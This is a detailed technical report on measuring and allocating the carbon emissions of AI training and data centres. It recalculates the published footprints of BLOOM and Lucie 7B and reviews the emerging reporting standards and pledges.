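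According to Cundall, whether embodied or operational carbon is larger depends on a data centre's power supply. RIBA Journal reports that, in Cundall's analysis, operational carbon overshadows upfront embodied carbon if the power is non-renewable, but upfront embodied carbon may account for two-thirds of the building's life-cycle emissions if renewable power becomes standard. Arup similarly estimates that operation accounts for about 80% of British data centres' emissions today, and that embodied carbon would account for nearly 100% on fully renewable power.

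Lin's figures allow a rough check. A data centre with 1 MW of computers in constant use and a PUE of 1.2 consumes about 10,500 MWh a year. The next table compares the emissions from that electricity with the 98 tonnes a year for the building and its equipment, again leaving out the computers. The figures for wind, nuclear and solar power come from Ansett's guide and include emissions from making the turbines and panels.

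| Electricity | kg CO2e per MWh | Operational tonnes a year | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of the Olmo 3 cluster in Texas | 332 | 3,490 | 3% |
| Solar | 45 | 473 | 17% |
| Nuclear | 12.5 | 131 | 43% |
| Wind | 5 | 53 | 65% |
| Renewable power counted as zero | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Cundall's estimate of two-thirds is therefore plausible for a site that runs on wind, but too high for one that runs on solar power if the account includes making the panels. The usual practice of counting renewable electricity as zero-emission would raise the figure to 100%. Because the two-thirds covers only upfront emissions, part of the remaining third could come from replacement equipment.

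Many new American sites meet the first condition but not the second. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research company, reported in 2026 that gas power dominates new construction, with 58 GW in development in Texas alone.

### Why ordinary building benchmarks fit badly

Floor area is a poor unit for a building whose purpose is to supply power and remove heat. Lin's model has about 1,200 square metres of floor, so its embodied carbon at opening is about 1,530 kg per square metre. Suppose the operator fits 2 MW of computers into the same building by doubling the power and cooling equipment and changing nothing else. Embodied carbon per square metre rises 67%, to about 2,550 kg, but embodied carbon per megawatt falls 16%, from 1,830 to 1,530 tonnes. A limit per square metre would give the designer a reason to spread the same computers over more floor.

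AI makes the problem worse because its servers draw a lot of power for their size. Lin and colleagues allow an average of 6 kW for a whole rack, while a single server with eight H100 chips is rated at 10.2 kW.

Some operators have changed the unit they use to report embodied carbon. In 2024 the data-centre company AirTrunk introduced a ratio of embodied carbon from construction and fit-out to computing capacity, in tonnes of CO2e per kilowatt. Lin's model would come to about 1.8 on this measure. Other developers divide by the area of the data halls only, and EUDCA advises reporting both per square metre and per megawatt. A weakness of the per-kilowatt ratio is that it is the same for a half-empty site as for a full one.

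The assessment period also matters. Building standards usually assume 50 or 60 years, Huang and Wong give the average life of a data centre as 25 years, and Lin and colleagues use 15. An accountant who uses 15 years has to spread all of the shell's embodied carbon over that period unless a later user takes over the building.

The emissions an assessment leaves out can exceed those it counts. EUDCA notes that many assessments omit the mechanical and electrical systems and the external works. Williams (2022), in *How whole life carbon emissions assessments will reshape data centers*, lists substations, fuel tanks and the steel gantries that hold outdoor equipment among the parts that can add significantly to the total. Lin and colleagues omit medium-voltage switchgear because, at this size, the grid operator usually owns it. New power lines are also hard to assign to a data centre, because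 the utility builds them and other customers use them too.

On-site power plants are a larger omission. An assessor who treats a gas plant as energy infrastructure leaves out the emissions from making its turbines, and one who uses a combustion-only emission factor also leaves out the emissions from producing and transporting the gas. Lin and colleagues put these fuel-supply emissions at 185 kg per MWh, on top of 468 kg from burning the gas. For the 1 MW example, fuel supply adds about 1,900 tonnes a year, roughly 20 times the annual share of embodied carbon from the building and its equipment. Fuel-supply emissions are operational carbon and belong with the electricity, but an accountant has to check that the emission factor includes them.

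Refrigerant leaks from cooling equipment can also be missed, because building assessors count them as embodied carbon while companies report them under Scope 1. Ansett warns that they could be highly significant. Lin assumes that chillers lose 0.5% of their refrigerant annually, so leaks come to only about 4 tonnes a year in the model. A leakier system, or a refrigerant with a stronger warming effect, would raise that figure.

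### Do embodied-carbon rules cover data centres?

Some building rules cover data centres, but few have a limit designed for them. The EU buildings directive will require disclosure from 2028. A London planning policy requires development proposals to assess whole-life carbon emissions and reduce them. California's rules apply to large non-residential buildings, which would normally include data centres.

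The national limits in Denmark, France and the Netherlands have no separate value for data centres. Whether a limit applies depends on how the country classes a data centre, which could be as an office, an industrial building or an exempt facility. Denmark exempts power plants from its limit, so a power plant built beside a Danish data centre would probably be exempt even if the data hall were not.

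The pilot version of the UK Net Zero Carbon Building Standard, a voluntary scheme, sets a 2025 limit on data centres' upfront emissions of 745 kg per square metre. Ansett considers this unrealistic and proposes 1,500 kg as an initial benchmark, while acknowledging that data are limited. The data centre Lin models, at about 1,530 kg, would slightly exceed the proposed benchmark and be about twice the official limit. These are only two examples, both from firms that design or equip data centres, so they are weak evidence that 745 kg is impossible.

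Rules have less effect when they let assessors leave out equipment, as California's do. In the Ramboll example, cutting emissions from the structure, foundations and façade by 10% would lower total upfront emissions by only about 4%.

In April 2026 nine organisations founded the Greening AI Data Centres Coalition to agree on what counts as a green data centre. Its members include the organisations behind BREEAM and LEED, the World Green Building Council and the Climate Bonds Initiative. According to the Green Building Council of Australia's *World's leading building and climate organisations launch coalition to green AI data* (2026), the coalition's two priorities are to develop common criteria on energy, carbon, water, waste, biodiversity and effects on communities, and to support green bonds and loans for data centres that meet them.

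The announcement lists carbon but does not mention embodied carbon. The head of the Climate Bonds Initiative describes the solutions as clean energy, recycled water and reused heat, all of which concern operation. Several founders have added materials to their own schemes, so the coalition could easily do the same. Otherwise, a lender could call a data centre green without knowing the emissions from building it.

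### What technology companies report

Large technology companies attribute some of their supply-chain emissions to data centres, but a figure for construction alone is hard to separate out. Microsoft's *Cloud hardware emissions methodology* (2026) describes the supply chain for data-centre hardware, meaning computers rather than buildings, as one of the largest contributors to the company's Scope 3 emissions. *The Data Center Surge Has a Hidden Source of Carbon Emissions* (Raimonde, 2026) quotes Chris Magwood of the energy research organisation RMI as saying that technology companies have identified concrete in data centres as a key driver of their emissions.

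Lin and colleagues follow the GHG Protocol, putting the building shell under "purchased goods and services" and chillers and switchgear under "capital goods" with the servers. In the model's first year, computers make up 57% of embodied carbon, power, cooling and other equipment 37%, and the shell 6%. A reader given only the capital goods total could not tell how much carbon came from building the site.

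The totals also depend on how a company calculates them. Under the spend-based method, it multiplies its spending by average emissions per dollar, so higher prices raise its reported emissions even if it buys nothing more. *Carbon accounting and beyond* (2026), a life-cycle study of data centres, obtained 1.07 kg of CO2e per kWh with this method and 0.723 kg with average data on physical quantities, which was close to the result of its full life-cycle assessment. Spend-based estimates could therefore overstate emissions during a building boom, when equipment prices are high.

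Better carbon figures depend on more data from both equipment suppliers and data centre operators. GRESB's *Understanding embodied and operational carbon in data centers* calls the lack of product data for mechanical and electrical systems a critical barrier. According to an article from the surveyors' institution RICS, operators have not always shared their results, which makes benchmarks hard to set.

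### Assigning the building to one run

A training run uses a data centre's capacity for a limited time, so the natural unit is the megawatt-year, or one megawatt of computing capacity for one year:

**building emissions of a run = tonnes per MW-year × MW reserved × years**

The accountant should assign the data centre's embodied carbon to a training run using the capacity the site reserved for that run, not the chips' average power draw, because the operator had to buy enough chillers and switchgear for the peak.

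The hypothetical run uses 2,000 chips for 40 days. With eight chips per server, it needs 250 servers, which take up 2.55 MW of the data centre's capacity at 10.2 kW each. Forty days is 0.11 of a year, so the run uses 0.28 MW-years of capacity. At 98 tonnes per MW-year, its share of the embodied carbon of the building and equipment is about 27 tonnes, or 14 g per GPU-hour.

The figure of 98 tonnes per MW-year spreads each item's embodied emissions over that item's own life. If the operator closes the site after 15 years and nobody reuses anything, the 2,042 tonnes per MW of embodied emissions up to that point come to 136 tonnes per MW-year, and the run's share rises to 38 tonnes. An account should state which method it uses and whether its figure includes replacements.

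The building's share is about as large as the 28 tonnes emitted in making the chips and their host servers. An AI server draws so much power that it needs far more cooling and electrical equipment than an ordinary server for each tonne emitted in making it. The estimates for an H100 server with its host work out to 0.3 to 0.4 tonnes of embodied carbon per kilowatt. Computers cause a larger share of the embodied carbon in Lin's model, 82% over 15 years, because it assumes ordinary servers with 5 tonnes per kilowatt.

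The building's share appears smaller in Google's figures. Its study of TPUs assigns 109 kg of data-centre emissions to each v6e over six years. A v6e with its part of the host and cooling draws about 0.3 kW on average, which gives roughly 60 tonnes for each megawatt drawn for a year. This may be lower because Google's sites have less equipment per megawatt, or because the study has a narrower boundary. Google's total embodied figure already includes the building, so adding the building separately would count it twice.

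Analysts also have to decide how to count unused capacity. Lin's data centre runs at half its capacity, although the operator installed all the power and cooling equipment at the start. Assigning the unused half's emissions to the runs that take place doubles the hypothetical run's share to between 55 and 76 tonnes. Leaving those emissions out would make an operator that overbuilt appear no worse than one that had filled its site.

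## Totalling one training run and sharing the result among its users

The hypothetical run on 2,000 chips for 40 days has about 55 tonnes of embodied carbon, with 28 tonnes from making the chips and servers and 27 tonnes for the data centre. If its chips draw 650 W each and the overheads match Olmo 3's, it uses about 2,600 MWh. At the Texas cluster's 332 g of CO2 per kWh, that electricity emits about 865 tonnes, so the total is 920 tonnes, of which 6% is embodied. On French electricity at 21.7 g per kWh, the total is about 112 tonnes, and almost half is embodied.

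Accounts of real training runs are harder to interpret. Two of the most detailed cover BLOOM and Lucie 7B, open models trained on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France.

### BLOOM: one run, four totals

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) gives enough detail for a reader to add sources of emissions to the total one at a time. BLOOM took 118 days to train on 384 Nvidia A100 chips.

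| Boundary | Added (tonnes of CO2e) | Total (tonnes of CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the chips at work | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Plus power the servers draw just by being switched on | 14.6 | 39.3 |
| Plus making the chips and servers | 11.2 | 50.5 |
| Plus the rest of the project | 73.3 | 123.8 |

Luccioni and colleagues estimated the emissions from powering the chips by multiplying 1.08 million GPU-hours by the A100's rated 400 W, which gives 433 MWh, and then by the French grid's 57 g of CO2e per kWh.

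Luccioni and colleagues measured the other power directly. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning on the servers without running a job added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. The 14.6 tonnes come from scaling up the 64 kW, which they call idle consumption although the servers also draw it during training.

The 39.3 tonnes leave out the 27 kW drawn by infrastructure, which would add about 6 tonnes, though they are often taken to cover everything on the site. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, describes them as including infrastructure. Even without infrastructure, the figure is probably too high, because it assumes 400 W per chip, while 109 kW spread over 384 chips is only about 284 W each. Multiplying the measured 200 kW by the run's 2,838 hours gives 568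 MWh, or 32 tonnes for all the electricity, infrastructure included.

The hardware estimate is 3.6 tonnes for the chips plus 7.6 tonnes for the servers, based on 2,500 kg per server spread over six years. The 2,500 kg figure comes from a similar machine, because the manufacturer had not published one for the model in Jean Zay. The estimate leaves out network switches and cooling equipment.

The last step covers all 3.46 million GPU-hours of the project, and the published total seems to contain an error. Luccioni and colleagues calculate 66.3 tonnes for the chips' electricity across the whole project and 73.3 tonnes for the hardware and idle power, which add up to 139.6 tonnes. Their printed total of 123.8 tonnes is instead the sum of the 73.3 and the 50.5 for the final run, which already includes that run's hardware and idle power. About 140 tonnes is the better figure for the project.

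The often-repeated claim that the final run caused 37% of BLOOM's emissions is based only on emissions from the chips' electricity, 24.7 tonnes out of 66.3. Some of the other 63% came from models that the project released, such as one with 1 billion parameters. An accountant could reasonably treat those as separate products instead of development for the large model.

The Lucie study gives an emission factor of 21.7 g per kWh for Jean Zay's electricity in 2024, while Luccioni and colleagues used 57 g. At 21.7 g, the electricity behind the 39.3 tonnes would have emitted 15 tonnes, and the embodied share of the final run would rise from 22% to 43%. Outsiders' estimates can be further off. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) put BLOOM at 220 tonnes because its model assumed the wrong training location and electricity mix.

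### Lucie 7B: recalculating a published total

Lucie's developers used a newer part of Jean Zay, with 1,456 H100 chips in 364 servers. In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré calculated a year's emissions for all of that equipment and then assigned Lucie its share.

| Equipment | Emissions from making it (tonnes) | Assumed life (years) | Tonnes per year |
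|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and chips | 748 | 10 | 74.8 |
| Storage | 541 | 9 | 60.1 |
| Power equipment | 268 | 25 | 10.7 |
| Cooling system | 612 | 20 | 30.6 |
| Refrigerant leaks and diesel | – | – | 18.0 |
| Total | 2,169 | – | 194.2 |

Storage accounts for almost as much per year as the servers and chips. Many accounts leave it out, including BLOOM's.

The equipment uses 10,299 MWh a year, which emits 223.5 tonnes at 21.7 g per kWh. Adding the 194.2 tonnes from the table brings the year's total to 417.7 tonnes. The chips ran for 11.39 million GPU-hours, so each GPU-hour accounts for 36.7 g. Training Lucie took 574,564 GPU-hours, so its share is 21.1 tonnes.

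By the same figures, the run used about 0.90 kWh of electricity per GPU-hour, or 520 MWh in total, which produced 11.3 tonnes of emissions. The study counts the remaining 9.8 tonnes as manufacturing.

| Case | Operational (tonnes) | Embodied (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 11.3 | 9.8 | 21.1 | 46% |
| Refrigerant and diesel counted as operational | 12.2 | 8.9 | 21.1 | 42% |
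| Servers and chips last 4 years, not 10 | 11.3 | 15.5 | 26.7 | 58% |
| Grid at 332 g per kWh | 172 | 9.8 | 182 | 5% |
| Grid at 332 g per kWh and 4-year life | 172 | 15.5 | 188 | 8% |

The grid affects the total most. The same run in Texas would have emitted almost nine times as much, and the hardware's embodied carbon would have been a small part of the total. In France, embodied carbon can be the smaller or the larger part, depending on the assumed life of the hardware.

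Ten years is a long assumed life for AI chips. It reflects the operator's practice of running them hard for five or six years and then moving them to lighter work, but no H100 has yet reached that age. Dividing by years also assigns the same emissions to a quiet year as to a busy one. Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a method for companies that buy AI services, that time-based amortisation can misallocate emissions if use varies over the equipment's life. If the chips did 90% of their lifetime work in the first six years, each of those years would be assigned 112 tonnes instead of 75, and Lucie's embodied share would be 11.7 tonnes.

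The study counts refrigerant leaks and generator diesel as manufacturing emissions, although both occur every year. The diesel is clearly operational, while refrigerant can be counted as either operational or embodied. Moving only the diesel barely changes the operational share. The study also puts refrigerant emissions at 15 tonnes a year, but 14 kg at 1,430 kg of CO2e per kilogram is 20 tonnes. Lucie's share of the difference is about a quarter of a tonne.

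The study leaves out the building, which is more than 50 years old, for lack of data. This has little effect on the total, because the study counts the power and cooling equipment, and a new shell would add roughly 0.3 tonnes at the rate in Lin's model. Leaving out failed runs and earlier experiments is more serious. Léobet and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the footprint by an unknown factor, and the other projects with known figures suggest that the factor could be large. They also left out transport as negligible, but it accounted for 17% of the emissions from making and moving one of Google's machines.

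### Dividing the total among uses

A company that uses a model may want to know its own share of the emissions from training it. Bashir and colleagues start from a simple division:

**a = T ÷ N**

T is the total emissions from training the model, and N is the number of requests it answers over its working life. A request is one message or task that a user or a program sends to the model. Dividing T by N gives a, each request's share of the training emissions. A server's embodied carbon can be spread over its working hours in the same way.

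Answering a request also takes electricity and hardware. If c stands for the emissions of answering one request, the model's lifetime emissions are T + N × c, and training's share of them, f, is:

**f = T ÷ (T + N × c)**

Luccioni and colleagues ran the finished BLOOM model on 16 chips in a Google data centre for about 18 days. It answered 230,768 requests, and running it emitted about 340 kg of CO2e, so c is about 1.5 g per request. With T at 50.5 tonnes, the model would have to answer about 34 million requests for its use to emit as much as the final run. At the test's rate of 558 requests an hour, that would take about seven years.

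The test also shows a weakness in the formula, which treats c as fixed. About three-quarters of the electricity went to keeping the model in memory, whether or not anyone was using it, so c would have been much lower with ten times as many users. A busy model therefore has a lower c as well as a higher N.

Bashir and colleagues calculated f for a much larger model, one that took about 45,000 MWh to train. Their narrow boundary covers the final run, and the wide one adds development. (These are the first two tiers of a reporting scheme they propose.)

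| Training's share (f), by boundary | 10 million requests a day | 100 million | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Wide | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

Training can account for 2% or 99% of the emissions per request for the same kind of model, depending mostly on how many requests the model serves. On the narrow boundary, training and use account for equal emissions at roughly 170 million requests a day.

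Feist's objection to judging buildings by their embodied share applies here too. T is the same all along a row, so a share of 2% is not a reason to ignore training. The share is small because the model is used so much. At an average US grid intensity of about 370 g per kWh, generating 45,000 MWh emits more than 16,000 tonnes, however many people use the model afterwards.

The division is most useful for comparing models that do the same job. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) argues that the footprint of a unit of use should include training, experiments and hardware as well as the computing that serves the request, so that a change affecting several stages can be judged fairly. The calculation is the same as for triple glazing. In an invented example, one model has T of 100 tonnes and c of 0.2 g, while the developers of another emitted 300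 tonnes to reduce c to 0.1 g. The extra 200 tonnes are offset after 2 billion requests. A developer who expects fewer requests should prefer the first model.

### Requests, tokens or chip time

Bashir and colleagues cite studies in which the resources for one request vary sixfold within a single model and more than 25-fold across types of task. If a model answers 900 requests of 100 tokens and 100 requests of 4,000 tokens, dividing T by requests would assign 10% of the training emissions to the senders of the long requests, while dividing by tokens would assign them 82%.

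Tokens track the amount of computation more closely, and providers already count them for billing. But they have no meaning for a model that makes images, and two language models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Chip time is the fairest measure and works for any kind of model, but users never see it, and a provider would have to forecast how much of it future requests will need. Bashir and colleagues recommend tokens for language models and chip time for comparisons across different kinds of model. Customers need to know which unit a provider uses.

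Bistline and colleagues divide training emissions among users by the number of tokens each one uses. They assume that training emitted 10,000 tonnes and that the model will process 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime, which gives 0.1 kg per million tokens. Their hypothetical customer, a small financial company, uses 17,600 million tokens a year, so its share of training emissions is 1.8 tonnes out of a location-based total of 5.4 tonnes. Training would account for 83% of the company's total if the lifetime volume were 10 trillion tokens, and 5% if it were 1,000 trillion.

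Both inputs are uncertain. The 10,000 tonnes are based on Meta's figure of 11,390 tonnes for a Llama model, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4's final training is about 13 times that. A model with Grok 4's training emissions would need to process about 1,500 trillion tokens to reach the same 0.1 kg. Bistline and colleagues therefore advise developers to report training on a separate line, so that the least certain number does not obscure the others.

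The Mistral Large 2 assessment gives a single total of 20,400 tonnes for training and 18 months of use, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment*. A customer cannot get the training total, T, from this figure, and so cannot work out a share of it or compare it with another model's training total.

### When nobody knows how long a model will last

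N is unknown on the day a provider first has to publish a. Bashir and colleagues list how long several models stayed in service: about 13 months for Claude 2, 14 for Llama 2, 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25 for GPT-4. A server's life is easier to predict because it wears out and is expensive to replace. A model doesn't wear out, and its provider retires it when something better appears, often a competitor's product that nobody could have foreseen during training.

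They propose that the provider start with a cautious estimate of N, revise it every quarter or year based on actual use, and publish a final figure when it retires the model.

The final reconciliation matters because a provider that overestimates demand would otherwise leave some emissions uncounted. Suppose a provider emits 2,400 tonnes in training a model and expects 24 billion requests over two years, so it assigns 0.1 g to each request. If it retires the model after 16 billion requests, customers have accounted for 1,600 tonnes and the other 800 are uncounted. The reconciliation spreads all 2,400 tonnes over the 16 billion requests, which raises the figure to 0.15 g. Customers who have already published their annual reports would have to correct them or leave this figure a third too low, and it is doubtful that many would correct them.

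Providers also keep training models after release, with safety training or new data. They can treat each update as a new model with its own T and N, which is simple but makes the emissions per request jump. Or they can add the update's emissions to the original T and spread whatever has not yet been allocated over the remaining requests. No standard specifies which method to use, so anyone reporting emissions should state which one they chose.

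A developer does not have to divide training emissions among users in its annual report, because the GHG Protocol's corporate standard counts them in the year they occur instead of spreading them over later use. The report is therefore a good record of what was emitted and when, but it is little help in estimating the emissions from a single request.

### Open models

The developer of a model that anyone can download never sees most of its use, so even the final reconciliation is impossible. Bashir and colleagues suggest download counts, samples of requests or surveys as rough substitutes. Downloads are a weak proxy because one copy may answer a single question on a laptop while another may serve a company's customers for a year.

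Other developers also adjust open models for particular tasks (fine-tuning), compress them or merge them with others, and each step takes compute. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, estimate that the models derived from Llama 3 took between 0.5 and 3 times as much compute as the original training, which took 7.7 million GPU-hours.

Their evidence does not support the upper end. They cite 146 documented derivatives at 1 to 500 GPU-hours each, or at most 73,000 GPU-hours in total, which is under 1% of the original. In a summary of the paper, Raza and colleagues put the number of published derivatives at more than 50,000. Even 50,000 derivatives would have to average about 460 GPU-hours each to reach three times the original. That is close to the 500 GPU-hour maximum, and many derivatives are compressed copies that take minutes or hours to make. Training the derivatives therefore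 probably took much less than three times the original's compute. Nobody has measured how much people use them.

### Counting the same training twice

If training a base model emits 1,000 tonnes and three companies each emit another 10 tonnes fine-tuning it, the true total is 1,030 tonnes. If each company reports the base model's emissions along with its own, and the original developer reports them too, the four reports add up to 4,030 tonnes. If everyone assumes that somebody else has reported the base model's emissions, the reports add up to 30 tonnes.

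Bashir and colleagues describe three ways out, none of which is yet a convention:

- Only the original developer reports the training, and everyone else reports their own fine-tuning and use.
- The developer publishes a figure per download or per request, and users add it to their accounts.
- Each user declares a fraction of the training emissions and explains the method.

Having only the original developer report training emissions is the safest way to add up emissions across an industry. But a user choosing between two models then sees no difference in training emissions, because neither model adds any to the user's account. A figure per request solves that problem for models the developer serves itself, but it is only as good as the estimate of N. Letting users declare their own fractions seems the weakest method, since nothing makes the fractions add up to one.

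*Data & Impact Accounting*, an online tool from Canada's Vector Institute, where Raza works, applies a version of the rule that everyone reports only what they add. It records the extra training for each model in a family, then adds up the figures and removes duplicates where developers have merged models. The family totals are minimums because many developers disclose nothing.

Distillation needs its own rule. Bistline and colleagues propose counting the compute the teacher model used to write its answers as part of the new model's training, while the teacher's own training emissions stay with the teacher. They compare this with recycled aluminium, whose embodied energy includes reprocessing but not the original smelting. The EU's compute threshold also leaves the teacher's training out of the new model's total. The rule prevents double counting and rewards developers for reusing work. It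 also gives a distilled model a low figure even though the model could not exist without the teacher, so a buyer should not read that figure as the emissions from producing the same ability from scratch.

### Checks for judging someone else's total

- Multiply the published inputs together. Both accounts from Jean Zay contain a sum that does not match its parts, and both errors came to light with a calculator.
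- Find out which runs the total covers. A final run alone was a sixth of Olmo 3's emissions and a much smaller part of Moshi's compute.
- See whether the electricity is measured or comes from the chips' rated power, and whether it includes the rest of the servers, idle machines and cooling.
- Look for the grid's emission factor, its year and its place, and prefer the location-based figure. If the factor is missing, ask for the MWh and apply one.
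- Check the assumed life and utilisation of the hardware, then recalculate with four years. If embodied carbon overtakes operational carbon, the account should not make a claim about which is larger.
- Read what sits under "manufacturing" and what is missing from it, especially host servers, storage, and power and cooling equipment.
- For any exclusion, ask how big it is. Bashir and colleagues note that life-cycle standards typically allow assessors to leave out a process only if it is below about 1% of energy or mass, and development is far above that.
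- Separate training from use. If the account gives only one figure for both, it cannot support a comparison of training runs.
- For a figure per request or per token, ask for T, N and the unit, and whether N is a forecast or a count.
- If the model builds on another, ask who has already reported the base model's emissions.

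## Designing a reporting rule: what carries over from construction

Developers have no common rule for reporting the carbon of a training run, so readers have a lot to check in each account. For buildings, governments settled the method, collected declarations and then set limits. Each of these steps has a counterpart in AI, and industry groups and standards bodies have started on several. Limits are the hardest to copy because AI has no unit that works as well as the square metre does for buildings.

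### A category rule for equipment

Servers, chillers and switchgear are factory products, so a product category rule suits them as well as it suits concrete. Open Compute Project (2025) announced a common format for reporting the embodied carbon of data-centre equipment, developed with the iMasons Climate Accord, another industry group. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have written a draft category rule with Fraunhofer IZM, a German electronics research institute, according to *From Fragmented Data to Open Standards*, a talk abstract from the storage-industry association SNIA. The draft classifies hardware so that all assessments of a given kind of server use the same boundary, and it grades the quality of suppliers' carbon data.

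These technology companies buy the equipment, and their orders are probably large enough to persuade suppliers to publish data. Few builders have as much influence over a cement maker. ITPro's *Environmental product declarations are the latest big tech obsession* reports that the same four companies signed a letter supporting environmental product declarations (EPDs).

Chips and memory cause at least two-thirds of the emissions from making an Nvidia GPU board, so the rule will help less until their makers supply good data. Fraunhofer IZM is working with the Semiconductor Climate Consortium on how to assess individual chips, and expects the industry to act on its recommendations by March 2027. Even with complete equipment data, a developer would have to decide which experiments to count and how to divide the total among users.

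### A category rule for models

Bashir and colleagues think a full category rule for AI training is premature because developers disagree about its scope and have published too little data. They instead propose three reporting tiers, based on the obstacles developers face.

| | Tier 1: reportable now | Tier 2: needs more data | Tier 3: needs agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Final run | Also experiments and data processing | How to share a base model's training among its users |
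| Electricity | Whole system for the final run, with idle power and cooling | Whole system for all activities | How to share a cluster's power among simultaneous users |
| Hardware | Embodied carbon from public estimates | Embodied carbon from company and supplier data | A standard way to calculate it |
| Grid | Yearly average, location-based | Hourly | Which kind of emission factor to use |

Tier 1 would cover final runs, which caused only 15% of Olmo 3's emissions. Developers would have to estimate the size of anything they left out, which partly makes up for this. The ratio of development GPU-hours to final-run GPU-hours belongs in Tier 1, because a developer can calculate it from its own job logs, which is no harder than measuring a server's idle power.

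ETSI, a European standards body, and the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, have jointly written a more complete method. The ITU published its version in February 2026 as Recommendation L.1801. Under ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), which has the same technical content, assessors must include the hardware's raw materials and manufacture, divide a shared data centre's life-cycle impact among its users according to use, and report training separately.

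The assessor still chooses the boundary, the unit and the basis for dividing shared impacts, and may declare only partial compliance, so two assessments could both follow the guidelines and not be comparable. The guidelines also differ from other proposals. For example, if a new model learns from an older one, they would assign part of the older model's training emissions to the new model, while Bistline and colleagues would leave all of those emissions with the older one. The ITU's work programme lists four Chinese companies, Nokia, Orange, Colombia and the French telecoms regulator as supporters of the joint text. None of them is a leading AI developer, so the companies with the largest training runs may feel little commitment to it.

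The Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) for AI gives a score rather than a full assessment. A developer adds the emissions from electricity to a share of the hardware's embodied carbon and divides by a unit of output. Bashir and colleagues note that the specification lets whoever applies it choose the boundary and the model's lifetime. In 2024, France's standards body, AFNOR, published AFNOR SPEC 2314, a guide to "frugal AI" that covers measuring and reducing an AI service's environmental impact. According to ETSI, a European committee has been drafting a standard, also called Frugal AI for short, since autumn 2024.

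### What researchers have measured so far

The evidence is thin, as Bashir and colleagues say. *From Cradle to Cloud*, published in May 2026, sorted 61 works from 2019 to 2025 by the stages they cover. Many cover several. The last column gives each stage's share of emissions in the Olmo 3 account, which is too recent for the review to include.

| Stage | Works covering it | Share of Olmo 3's emissions |
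|---|---|---|
| Making hardware | 20 | 4% |
| Data-centre infrastructure | 25 | Overheads only, within the other rows |
| Creating and preparing data | 5 | 16% |
| Experiments | 8 | 65% |
| Training | 31 | 15%, with final post-training |
| Adapting a model after training | 0 | Within the rows above |
| Running the model for users | 36 | Not counted |
| End of life | 8 | Not counted |

Experiments and data creation caused about four-fifths of Olmo 3's emissions, but few of the works cover them. No work treats adaptation after training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as a separate stage, though reinforcement learning alone took 17% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours.

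The review recommends that researchers name the stages they cover, report kilowatt-hours and location-based emissions, and measure electricity directly with software such as CodeCarbon. It also suggests that governments could limit funding and contracts to developers who disclose these figures. Public buyers could do this without waiting for a law on AI emissions.

### Declarations before limits

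Danish politicians based their limits on data about what builders were already achieving. No regulator has similar data for AI, and most of the detailed accounts come from small or public projects. Bashir and colleagues put the electricity for the final run alone at under 500 MWh for BLOOM and over 200,000 MWh for the largest reported runs. A limit set between those figures would be little more than a guess.

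The European Union already requires model providers to document energy use, though customers can't see the figures. The most recent international step is a voluntary pledge that ITU and the Turkish presidency launched at the COP31 climate talks in Antalya on 16 November 2026 (ITU, 2026). The same day, allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026) reported 80 endorsements and 271 commitments.

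Signatories to COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* promise to power AI infrastructure sustainably, manage AI responsibly over its life, support environmental reporting, and fund AI for climate action. The pledge creates no new obligations. Governments can also opt into further commitments, such as gradually asking AI providers to disclose energy and environmental data.

None of the examples under these four promises mentions the emissions from making chips or buildings, but a footnote refers signatories to L.1801, which requires assessors to count the emissions from making hardware. The ITU says yearly tracking until 2030 will ensure accountability, but the pledge only invites signatories to review their collective progress at each year's talks. World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) had called for accountability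 as well as ambition when the presidency released the text in October.

Companies may object that declarations expose trade secrets. Readers could roughly infer the scale of a developer's research from its GPU-hours and the location of its data centre from the grid factor. *From Cradle to Cloud* found that some works use the average US factor to avoid revealing a location.

In construction, an EPD partly addresses confidentiality by giving a product's impacts without its recipe. A verifier could likewise check a developer's logs and publish only the totals, though anyone could still divide the tonnes by the megawatt-hours to get the grid factor. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* adds that analysts can use averages where companies withhold data, and that some companies already publish related figures. OpenAI, for example, has announced how many tokens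 its models process.

### Default values for missing data

Builders need default values because they can't make a supplier publish an EPD. AI developers have the same problem with chips, host servers and rented data centres. But they don't need a supplier to tell them how much compute their own experiments used, so a rule should allow no default for development compute.

ETSI's guidelines rank measured data first and global averages last, but provide no cautious default values. Assessors therefore choose their own, and estimates of embodied carbon based on plausible assumptions range from 3 to 39 g per GPU-hour.

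Suppose a regulator set the default for embodied carbon at 39 g per GPU-hour, and a developer's own data showed that the true figure was 15 g. With the power and overheads of Olmo 3's pretraining, a GPU-hour uses about 1.36 kWh. At the Texas cluster's 332 g per kWh, that electricity emits about 450 g, so using the default would raise the total by only 5%. At the French figure of 21.7 g per kWh, it emits about 30 g, and the default would raise the total by more than half. These figures leave out the data centre. Cautious defaults would therefore encourage better data mainly on clean grids, where embodied carbon matters most.

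Chip makers have published so few figures that an AI rule might have to suspend any penalty for using default data, as France did for buildings. A regulator could start with average values and announce a date for replacing them with cautious ones.

### Separate lines for embodied and operational carbon

France limits the emissions from a building's materials and energy separately, while Denmark combines them in one limit. Reporting embodied and operational emissions separately suits AI better because readers use the two figures for different decisions.

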